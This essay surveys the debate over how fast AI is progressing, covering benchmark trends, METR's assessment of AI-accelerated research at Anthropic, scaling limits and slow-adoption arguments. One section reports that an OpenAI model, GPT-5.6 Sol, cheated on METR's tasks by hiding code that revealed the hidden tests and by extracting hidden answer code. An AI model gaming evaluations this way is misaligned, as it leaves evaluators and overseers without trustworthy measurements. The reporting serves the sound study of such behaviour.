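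The earlier rate, an average of 8 points a year, is less certain. The frontier rose by only 1.4 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and an updated version in April 2024, so the average depends on larger gains before GPT-4, and Epoch warns that its scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. The later rate has better support, since the frontier rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 15 points a year.

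The ECI and the time horizon show similar rates of progress. If five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon, a gain of 8 points a year implies a doubling every seven and a half months, and 15 points a year implies one every four months. Those figures are close to METR's older and newer trends, respectively. Some of this agreement is to be expected, because the five-point conversion comes from models scored on both measures.

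OpenAI reports slightly faster progress on its own version of the index, 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report.

In April, Epoch AI also looked for acceleration in four measures and found it in three, including the ECI and the time horizon. It cautioned that the results provide little evidence about progress outside programming and mathematics, two subjects in which a computer can easily check answers.

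AI progress has come from better software as well as larger computers. Ho and colleagues estimated that training a model to a given capability takes about one-sixth as much computing power each year as it did the year before.

People who think progress is fast also point to how quickly models approach the maximum score on benchmarks. When Epoch AI compared GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5, it found that most benchmarks on which GPT-3 scored meaningfully had saturated before GPT-5 came out. OpenAI's o3 scored 93% on MMLU, a 2020 test of academic knowledge, and its o4-mini scored 99% on HumanEval, a 2021 set of programming problems. Both benchmarks stopped being useful for comparing frontier models within five years. A benchmark's lifetime also depends on how difficult its designers made it, so short lifetimes are weaker evidence of speed than a trend across many tests.

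### What the companies report about AI-assisted research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents, models that carry out many steps with software tools, complete research tasks on their own. From March to October, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

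OpenAI measured these rates on its own work, and they range from 25% for writing the code that runs finished models to 79% for monitoring training runs. The company warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. The figures understate the improvement if researchers began handing over harder work, and overstate it if they learned to avoid the agents' weak spots.

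OpenAI's researchers evidently find the agents valuable. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of them a day in October, at list prices. When OpenAI asked staff what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. But according to the Russian report, specialists at the company said the key ideas behind its GPT-6 Astra model still came mostly from people.

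Anthropic has reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated what that implies for research. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so eight times the code means much less than eight times the research, but in all his economic models a researcher's effective output still more than doubled. He assumed that each line of code was as good and as concise as before, which is doubtful if AI writes longer code than people do. He notes that some colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

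Workers' estimates of their own gains from AI are hard to interpret. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI tools made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR gave reasons to suspect that such answers are too high. In a separate review, METR (2026) recommended that Anthropic survey more of its staff, reframe its questions and offer more detailed answer options.

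### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from an 11-week METR investigation, published on 5 November and quoted at length in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

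METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) had not caused the acceleration. It attributed most of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in research. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez puts METR's best guess at about 80%. She says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but that METR didn't think they could explain why it lasted.

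Staff estimates were much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees who used the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. If they were right, something else must have been holding research back, because the models were improving only about twice as fast. The employees may also have been thinking of the tasks where AI helps most.

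Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help its competitors. METR also acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. Epoch's scores partly support this. In August 2025, Anthropic's best public model was 5.6 points behind GPT-5, but by June 2026 Anthropic had the highest score. Its best public model had gained 18 points in ten months, of which 5.6 closed the gap with OpenAI. But catching up can't account for everything METR saw, because Anthropic's internal models were better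 than any the public had used. Naam also cites economists who think increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule that out, because a company can also spend more on experiments and staff.

The unreleased internal models are central to the argument that people underestimate progress. Mowshowitz writes that, from public models alone, one could plausibly argue that the rate of progress had not changed apart from a jump at Mythos. The unreleased models' scores make that argument much harder to defend. Someone who carefully followed every public release could therefore have reached a reasonable conclusion and still underestimated how fast Anthropic was progressing.

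Even specialists had expected less acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, concluded from the report that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which Rodriguez describes as two years of progress in one. In August, Anthropic had said it did not believe its models had reached that point. Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck* quotes Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project as very worried that humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months.

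### From test scores to general ability

The weakest step in the argument is inferring general ability from these scores. METR already acknowledged in 2025 that capabilities were increasing rapidly only "in some sense", and that it was unclear how this corresponded to real-world effects.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has a unit that always represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always represents the same difference in temperature. METR makes a more modest case for measuring task length. It argues that AI agents tend to fail more because they can't string many steps together than because they lack the skill for any single step, and that the time a task takes a human expert strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. Task length can therefore be useful without being a true scale of general ability.

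Another difficulty is that developers can train models most effectively on work that a computer can check. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and, according to Newsroom America, included tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff didn't consider any of the results useful, though the designs had improved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Opus 5.5. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks that require judgement to remain hard to establish. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models struggled to learn from experience in a complex board game.

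People who expect rapid change also reply that AI doesn't have to be good at everything. Rodriguez describes a loop in which AI takes over a large share of coding and experiments, the next model arrives sooner, and that model does even more of the work. Progress in programming alone could start such a loop. How far it could run without people depends partly on judgement, because someone still has to decide which research is worth doing.

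Naam tests the step more directly by comparing benchmark results with work inside AI companies. He calculates that models reach 80% success only on real tasks of up to about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on the ECI and METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times as long. A defender could answer that 33 times is only about five doublings, so at four months each, real work would lag the benchmark by about 20 months. This assumes that the length of tasks models can complete grows as fast in real work as on the benchmark, but Naam finds that the length for 80% success at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October.

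OpenAI's figures give more support to the view that progress is fast when a lower success rate is acceptable. In October its agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, compared with 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March. If the mix of tasks stayed similar, the length of task they could complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. The agents may be getting much better at long tasks while remaining unreliable at some short ones. That already helps a researcher who can check their work and discard the failures, but not a firm that needs the work to be right the first time.

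## The case that progress is slowing or overstated

People doubt that AI is advancing quickly for different reasons. Some think the current way of building models is nearing its limits. Others accept that benchmark scores keep rising but think they exaggerate what models can do. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna reject the idea that these systems are progressing towards intelligence. These claims need separate replies, because a record benchmark score counts against the idea that the method has stalled but won't persuade anyone who distrusts the benchmark.

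### The scaling wall of 2024

For years, AI companies improved their models mainly by making them bigger and giving them more data and computing power. In 2017, researchers at the Chinese company Baidu showed that these inputs improved performance by predictable amounts, and in 2020 OpenAI named such patterns "scaling laws". Because these laws are based on observation, they are not guaranteed to continue to hold.

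In November 2024, TIME described a run of reports that the gains from making AI models bigger were shrinking or had stopped. Reuters and Bloomberg had reported that leading companies were getting diminishing returns from scale, and The Information had reported that an unreleased OpenAI model, Orion, had disappointed in internal tests. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and once a champion of scaling, said that gains from bigger models had plateaued. Gary Marcus, who had warned since 2022 that progress would hit a wall, said, "Now it seems like we are stuck".

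Marcus thought the cause might be the limits of the technique or a shortage of fresh data. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI agreed that high-quality data was scarce in mathematics and reasoning. But he expected developers to find new methods at each stage, as they had before, and did not think overall progress would slow.

Sam Altman answered Marcus with "there is no wall". Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, replied in more detail that GPT-4 had come out 33 months after GPT-3 and used roughly 100 times as much computing power, and that only 19 months had passed since GPT-4. Another hundredfold increase could require a million specialised chips, more than any known cluster contained. On this view, the companies were between generations of models. Sevilla had also gathered from people at OpenAI and Anthropic that they had expected AI to be writing PhD theses by then, so even a considerable improvement might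 have disappointed them.

Evidence from the next two years weakened the claim that AI was stuck. Epoch AI later measured an acceleration, which it attributes to reasoning models. OpenAI had released the first of these models two months before the reports of a wall. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd notes the irony that Epoch's faster trend began in early 2024, when people were saying that pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, was hitting a wall.

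The narrower claim that making models bigger is no longer enough by itself has held up better. Much of the later progress came from a new technique, the reasoning step, as Erdil had expected. But models without that step also kept improving, so "stuck" is too strong a word for the older technique.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas have a more recent version of the argument, which Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises. They accept that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress requires more research spending than the one before. Progress could continue for a long time if investors keep funding it, but would stall if they refused to pay for the next step.

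### Zitron's argument about money

In *AI Is Slowing Down*, the technology columnist Ed Zitron (2026) thinks lenders will have to refuse to finance the data centres that companies plan to build. He uses an estimate that these plans total 190 gigawatts. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has put the cost at $80 billion to $100 billion per gigawatt. Zitron gives a total of $9.5 trillion to $15 trillion, though his own inputs multiply to between $15 trillion and $19 trillion. He estimates that lenders lend barely $250 billion a year for data centres and would have to lend two to four times as much.

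The AI companies would then have to earn the money back. Zitron counts about $375 billion in Anthropic's commitments to buy chips and computing power, and says the company can pay only if its revenue reaches the $174 billion a year it projects for 2029. He thinks the AI industry as a whole needs at least $3 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030.

The Context's *Is AI Progress Slowing Down?* points out that the slowdown in Zitron's title is in revenue growth, and that he explicitly sets aside whether the models are any good. He has a low opinion of the technology, and calls people who are excited about it either victims or perpetrators of a con. But his financial argument would work just as well if the models were excellent, because a company with a good product can still go bankrupt.

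If lenders pulled out, companies would buy fewer chips and run fewer experiments, and models would probably improve more slowly. But a slowdown in the coming years would not be evidence that models had already stopped improving when Zitron published his essay in June.

The financial evidence is also less one-sided than his title suggests. The Context reports that Uber spent a year's AI budget in a single quarter and then capped each employee at $1,500 a month. Uber evidently found AI expensive, but its staff also wanted far more of it than the company had planned. Todd thought revenue at the leading AI companies was accelerating because of Anthropic, though he thought Anthropic's growth might soon fall back to the industry's rate. Zitron has previously predicted trouble too early. He called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024, but Luu's *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*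 reports that Meta's revenue then grew by 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026.

### Flawed tests and favourable set-ups

Other sceptics distrust benchmark scores. SWE-bench Verified was for some time a standard test of programming ability. It consists of 500 problems from real software projects, and automatic tests check whether a model's fix works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

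The two faults distort scores in opposite directions. A model that memorized an answer in training scores higher than its programming ability warrants, while one that writes a sound fix may be marked wrong by a faulty test. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, so a capable model that had never seen the answers might score no higher than about 84%. New records above that level may reflect better memorization of what the tests accept.

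One flawed benchmark has little effect on a trend based on dozens. Combining benchmarks helps less when test questions leak into training data, because this can affect many benchmarks at once.

Scores also depend on the harness, the software that passes a task to the model, stores its notes and carries out its actions. On 3 September, the ARC Prize Foundation scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task.

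Both scores are legitimate, but they measure different things. The foundation uses the 62.7% to compare Astra with other models, because it comes from a harness that favours no developer. The 99.9% is a better guide to what Astra can do with a harness designed for it, which is what a customer would want to know. A reader who compared it with an older model's score on the standard harness would wrongly credit the model with 37 points that came from the harness. Still, the best model scored below 1% when the benchmark came out in March, so even the lower figure is a gain of more than 60 points in six months.

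### Three time horizons for one model

In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

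METR then had to decide how to score those attempts, and its estimate of Sol's 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on the decision.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

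The estimates differ so much partly because METR has few long tasks. When it discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of the tasks that would have been most informative. METR is also least sure how long the longest tasks take people. As of January, it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest.

A sceptic can fairly say that the 270-hour figure counts Sol's cheating as success. But the 11-hour figure may be too low, since a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to do the task honestly. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos. Observers could use that figure to argue that OpenAI had stalled, or the highest one to claim explosive progress.

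METR did not consider any of the three robust. It judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgement is sensible, but it can't be evidence for the trend, because METR used the trend to reach it.

### Naam's reading of OpenAI's research tasks

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, finding out how much AI contributes to its own development requires direct evidence from inside AI companies, not just better benchmarks. Ramez Naam bases his case against a runaway acceleration partly on such evidence.

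In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam cites an OpenAI chart showing how often the company's models completed research tasks with and without human help. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded unaided only 86% of the time. The length of task they could complete 80% of the time was about 15 minutes, no better in July than over the first seven months of 2026 as a whole. Naam estimates that the *AI 2027* scenario implied about 11 hours by July. An Anthropic chart shows a similar pattern, with Claude collaborating on or leading more than 90% of research and development tasks but completing none autonomously.

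Naam acknowledges that OpenAI's daily work differs from the benchmark tasks. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI is how far success on clean, well-specified tasks carries over to messy work. Researchers have tried to measure the gap using simulated vending machines and a real café and shop managed by AI.

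His data also stop just before a large change at OpenAI. Willison (2026) describes a company chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents stayed near $150 into July, then climbed to roughly $600 by late August. Willison guesses that staff had gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. By October, OpenAI's agents were succeeding much more often on long tasks, though the length of task they could complete 80% of the time had grown far more slowly.

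Naam expects AI to improve incredibly fast by the standards of nearly any other technology, but he doubts that it will soon improve itself in a runaway loop. He estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

On a simple reading, a loop sustains itself if each gain leads to another of the same size. If today's loop is a tenth to a fifth that strong, a gain of 10 points would lead to another one or two, then to a fraction of a point, and the total would level off between about 11 and 12.5, so AI would add to progress without causing runaway growth.

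Noahpinion quotes an opposing view from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects the loop to get much stronger. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics and competitive programming, where developers can check answers and let models practise thousands of times. Models in those fields went from worse than most people to better than the best people within a few years. Whether AI research follows the same path depends largely on how much of it a computer can check.

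### Has Anthropic's progress really doubled?

Naam also argued in September that progress had not yet accelerated. For much of the year, sceptics could cite Anthropic, which had found no sustained doubling of its pace. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputed the claim that individual staff had become four times as productive. It offered a low-confidence guess that AI sped up their work by a factor of about 1.55.

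Anthropic's position shifted within a few months. According to Mowshowitz, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times when it released Opus 5.5 in September. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a figure of 1.7 times from a later document on Haiku 5.5. METR's November investigation then put the figure at about two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

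On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in its safety policy at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of improvement. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest public model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, as Zinner says, but anyone who cites the filing as proof of a doubling is relying partly on Anthropic's forecast.

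METR's own "twice as fast" figure is also less certain than it sounds. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

The slow baseline could make the acceleration look much larger than it is. Suppose a company gains 8 points a year during a poor spell and 16 points a year afterwards. Its pace has doubled, but if its normal rate was 12 points, it has sped up by only a third from normal, and some of the apparent acceleration is recovery.

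Infobae adds that METR treated the staff's claim of twelvefold productivity as very weak evidence, because it came from quick Slack polls and because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster to the same degree. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much".

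These are good reasons to doubt that Anthropic's pace has doubled, but even the lowest estimate, 1.1, would mean that the company is improving its models slightly faster than before.

### Bender and Hanna's objection

All sides in these disputes assume that AI models are moving along some scale, and disagree about how far or how fast. Bender and Hanna reject that assumption. They regard a language model as a system that uses patterns in its training data to produce plausible text without understanding it. If that is right, a higher score shows that the model has become better at producing the text a knowledgeable person would write, but doesn't show that the model is closer to being knowledgeable itself.

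Their objection is to an inference that people often make without noticing. When a law student passes the bar exam, her examiners infer that she can probably advise a client, because the two abilities tend to go together in people. They may not go together in a model. Morris similarly argues that today's models have a very different mix of strengths and weaknesses from people, so users who see one impressive result can easily expect too much elsewhere.

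The usual reply is that progress in capability doesn't require intelligence or understanding. If a model fixes a bug in a program, the program works regardless of whether the model understood it. An employer can measure whether next year's model fixes more bugs without deciding whether it understands anything. Bender and Hanna could accept every such measurement and still deny that anyone is closer to building a thinking machine.

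The objection has more force against larger claims, such as the claim that rising scores show how far AI is from human-level intelligence. Anyone who claims this has to explain why success on tests should add up to a general ability. Defenders can point to results that nobody had written down for a model to imitate. Naam, for example, mentions OpenAI's report of an AI-generated proof that resolves the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. If the proof is correct, the model did more than repeat an existing one. That would not settle whether the model understood what it proved, and neither would the speed at which benchmark scores rise.

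## The case that capabilities move fast but their effects move slowly

A person can accept nearly every measurement of rapid progress and still expect working life to change slowly. The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan give the best-known version of this position in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay that compares AI to electricity. They expect AI to have profound effects, but over decades.

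In a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they explain that they chose the word "normal" to oppose the idea of AI as an impending superintelligence that ordinary constraints can't hold back. The word doesn't mean "minor" here. Their central claim is that AI does good or harm when people put it to use, and that many of the limits on its use lie outside the technology, so better models can't remove them.

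### Four stages from invention to reorganised work

In a talk also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the path from a new capability to economic change into four stages, each with its own measure and causes of delay.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
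| Products | An AI code editor | Studies comparing people with and without the tool | Models that can do a task but not reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisational change, laws and norms |

A model that succeeds nine times in ten can set a benchmark record, but a product built on it fails one customer in ten. Fixing those failures takes a long time when they are rare and varied. Prospect cites self-driving cars, which keep encountering unusual situations, and hospital systems that predict conditions such as sepsis but often fail in real use.

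Adoption depends on how quickly people learn and change their habits. Adaptation is slower because it usually requires many people to change at once. A doctor can start using a transcription tool on her own, but she can't rewrite the rules on who is liable for a diagnosis. Kapoor and Narayanan point to air traffic control, which still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

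Earlier technologies also took a long time to affect the economy. The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that the productivity gains from steam power came only after 1830, half a century after James Watt began selling his engine. At first, steam-powered industries were too small a part of the economy to change overall productivity much. Firms also had to reorganise to get the full benefit, by bringing workers into factories for steam and redesigning production lines for electricity.

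The analogy is imperfect because an AI company can put a new model in front of hundreds of millions of people overnight, while a steam engine had to be built and shipped. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that this has probably sped up the spread of AI slightly. But they distinguish deployment, which gives people access to the technology, from diffusion, which is people using it and changing how they work.

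### The speed limit on development

The argument so far allows capabilities to advance quickly even if society adopts them slowly. Narayanan goes further and argues that slow adoption holds back capabilities themselves. He thinks models have learned most of what they can from the internet and must now learn by doing real tasks inside organisations.

In their 2025 exchange, Cotra and Narayanan discuss two reasons this would impose a speed limit. Developers have to wait for data to accumulate, and people may not want to be test subjects while the system still has faults. Narayanan adds that the consequences of errors matter as much as the supply of data. He found AI tools that write research reports more useful than agents that shop online, because a user can ignore a bad paragraph but has to pay for a wrong purchase.

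Cotra had three replies. One was that skills may transfer. Companies can give a model millions of practice runs on games, code and simulations, and it might then need only 10,000 examples of real legal work, rather than 10 million, to become a lawyer (her numbers are illustrative). *Lab vs. Life*, a Second Thoughts commentary on the essay, describes a related suggestion that an AI with superhuman coding ability may have acquired general skills that let it advance elsewhere without much feedback.

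She also doubted that models can become reliable only through slow, task-by-task refinement. They may be unreliable because they lack one or two abilities, such as noticing their own mistakes and learning from a few examples. If those abilities reached human level, models could become reliable in many kinds of work at about the same time.

Her remaining reply was that companies might put just enough effort into products to keep investors interested, and use their best AI for AI research. Outsiders would then see little until very capable systems arrived all at once.

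Narayanan agreed that much of this could be tested. He said strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks would be evidence against the speed limit, as would any real-world skill that a company developed mostly in a laboratory, such as drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client. A personal assistant that could reliably send emails and book flights by 2026 would have shifted his view considerably.

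Results since then are mixed. In November 2026, METR reported that models were weak on tasks needing judgement, which is roughly what Narayanan would predict. But the models also improved at designing AI evaluations. That is compatible with some transfer, though it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from practice on similar work.

### How widely people and firms use AI

AI adoption looks much higher when measured by the number of users than by hours of use. In his talk, Narayanan cites figures showing that 40% of American adults use generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. He puts the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125–0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range imply that people produce about a quarter more in an hour with AI than in an hour without it, so the overall effect is small mainly because they use AI for so few hours.

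Kapoor and Narayanan also point to the slow uptake of reasoning models. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered them, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on a given day. The example is evidence against their argument too, because use rose dramatically after GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically in August 2025. A redesign quickly removed the need to pick a model from a menu, but the barriers in hospitals and courts are much harder to change.

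The US Census Bureau regularly surveys firms about their AI use. It first asked whether a business used AI to produce goods or services, then widened the question to any business function. A firm that used AI only for its marketing emails could therefore be newly counted as a user without having changed anything, and a chart that joins the two series would show a jump in adoption that partly reflects the wording. On a consistent question, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026).

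That growth is steady but not explosive. The survey also counts a firm with one chatbot subscription the same as a firm that has rebuilt its work around AI, so it mostly measures the third of Narayanan's stages.

In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey (2026) reports that among companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, the share expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year. Yet the share of respondents reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. These figures are self-reported, and the flat share doesn't show whether firms that already benefited were benefiting more.

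### What happened to the extra code

The most detailed evidence comes from programming, where AI is most advanced. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and used internal Microsoft data to see when each developer adopted AI tools.

Adopters may be busier people, so the economists matched each one with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Using the earlier year avoids comparing adopters with people whose AI use went undetected. But it could confuse the effect of AI with other changes between the two years, so the team also ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI as a check.

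The tools came in three generations. The first, autocomplete, suggests code as a developer types. The second edits code alongside the developer, and the third works alone until it finishes. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three.

| Output per developer | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
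| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at every step towards a finished product. Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues say this is because people still have to review the code and decide what to ship.

They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, which means that more of one can hardly replace the other. A simplified version with a single stage and equal weights shows how strict that limit is:

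output = (½ × AI^(−3) + ½ × human^(−3))^(−1/3)

Suppose the AI and human inputs both start at 1, so output is also 1. Doubling the AI input raises output to about 1.21. Multiplying the AI input by ten raises output to about 1.26, which is roughly the limit no matter how much AI is added. Further gains have to come from more human input, or from AI that takes over some of the human work.

Users saw even less of a change. The economists examined the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, and found more new apps overall since mid-2025 but no increase in how much people used new apps in the first three months after release. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, but the economists can't tell which from the data.

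The study can't measure software quality directly, and it leaves out software that companies write for internal use, where much of the benefit could be. The effect on releases of finished software roughly tripled over the three generations, from 10% with autocomplete alone. AI's effect on output may lag well behind its effect on coding but still be growing fast.

### How both sides can be right

MIT Sloan quotes one of its economists, who hears that developers can finish a day's work in minutes. That can be true even though the people who use their apps may have noticed little change.

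Similarly, McKinsey's flat profit figures are compatible with a rising time horizon and continued improvement in models. Kapoor and Narayanan apply the same distinction between capabilities and effects to their own supporters. They thought it strange that disappointment with GPT-5 won them readers, since their thesis predicts slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly.

Kapoor and Narayanan also limit the thesis. In a May 2026 post replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of jobs but not of safety, they noted that attackers can use a new model without waiting for organisations to adopt AI or for a compliance department to approve it. Whether misuse does serious damage depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same capability, so the slow spread of AI through offices offers little reassurance about cyberattacks.

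### Would automated AI research escape the limit?

The remaining disagreement is about what happens if AI takes over the work of improving AI, where many of the usual causes of delay are weakest. An AI company that uses its own model for research doesn't need outside customers or new laws, its staff are experts, and it can tolerate failed experiments. It also gets quick feedback from code and test scores.

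Kapoor and Narayanan think recursive self-improvement would still run into external limits, because a better technical design doesn't provide real-world data or get a hospital to change its procedures. In September 2025 they wrote that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. They acknowledged in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved it.

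METR's conclusion that AI had sped up Anthropic's research makes "nowhere close" harder to defend, but it doesn't show that the human bottleneck has gone. Anthropic's code output had grown far more than its pace of improvement, much as commits outgrew releases on GitHub. If AI also took over the slow parts of research, such as choosing which experiments to run, the bottleneck would disappear there even while it remained elsewhere.

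Cotra asked Narayanan to imagine seeing inside the companies and finding AI systems with the authority of team leaders, making purchasing decisions and moving large sums of money. He said that would substantially change his views. The METR investigation gave outsiders a partial look inside, and it found faster research but not that kind of delegated authority.

Even a runaway feedback loop in AI development wouldn't make courts or hospitals adopt AI immediately. But they could face a far more capable system after much less experience with its predecessors, which is why Cotra worries about effects that arrive late and suddenly.

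### Morris's charge of complacency

Morris thinks the normal-technology view, which she calls Normalcy, may lead the public and policymakers to believe they have more time to prepare than they do. She argues that people are bad at judging exponential growth, and that comparing AI with electricity encourages them to expect gradual change. As evidence of faster change, she cites layoffs at software companies, slower hiring of junior programmers, and Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model after the model found many critical security flaws.

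The jobs evidence is directly relevant to Kapoor and Narayanan's claim, but it comes from the occupation where they would expect AI to spread first. Mythos is a weaker counterexample, because attackers can make a model dangerous long before most firms have reorganised their work around it.

They also want governments to invest heavily in resilience, the ability to absorb unexpected harm, and they say no one knows what AI's social effects will be over the next few years. Morris's objection is stronger against their suggestion that people can worry less about how fast capabilities develop, because a government that watched only deployment could miss a change that began inside an AI company. In their exchange, Narayanan and Cotra both supported rules that would let outsiders see how AI companies use their own systems, which would partly address this problem.

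## How frequent small releases change the progress people perceive

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and within weeks the press was asking whether AI progress had stalled. Yet GPT-5 had the highest score of any model at the time on Epoch AI's index, about 24 points above GPT-4. One explanation is that roughly a dozen other models had set records between the two releases. People would have already seen most of the improvement by the time GPT-5 came out, and would have compared it with the most recent of those models instead of with GPT-4.

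If that is right, companies can make progress look slower by releasing models more often. But the launch also went badly, and some observers thought progress really had slowed.

### Expectations before the launch

Much of the expectation for GPT-5 came from its name. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 could take on many tasks without retraining, and GPT-4 was so much better than its predecessor that, according to Understanding AI, competitors needed a year to catch up. After GPT-4, people used "GPT-5" to mean the next generation of AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #61*.

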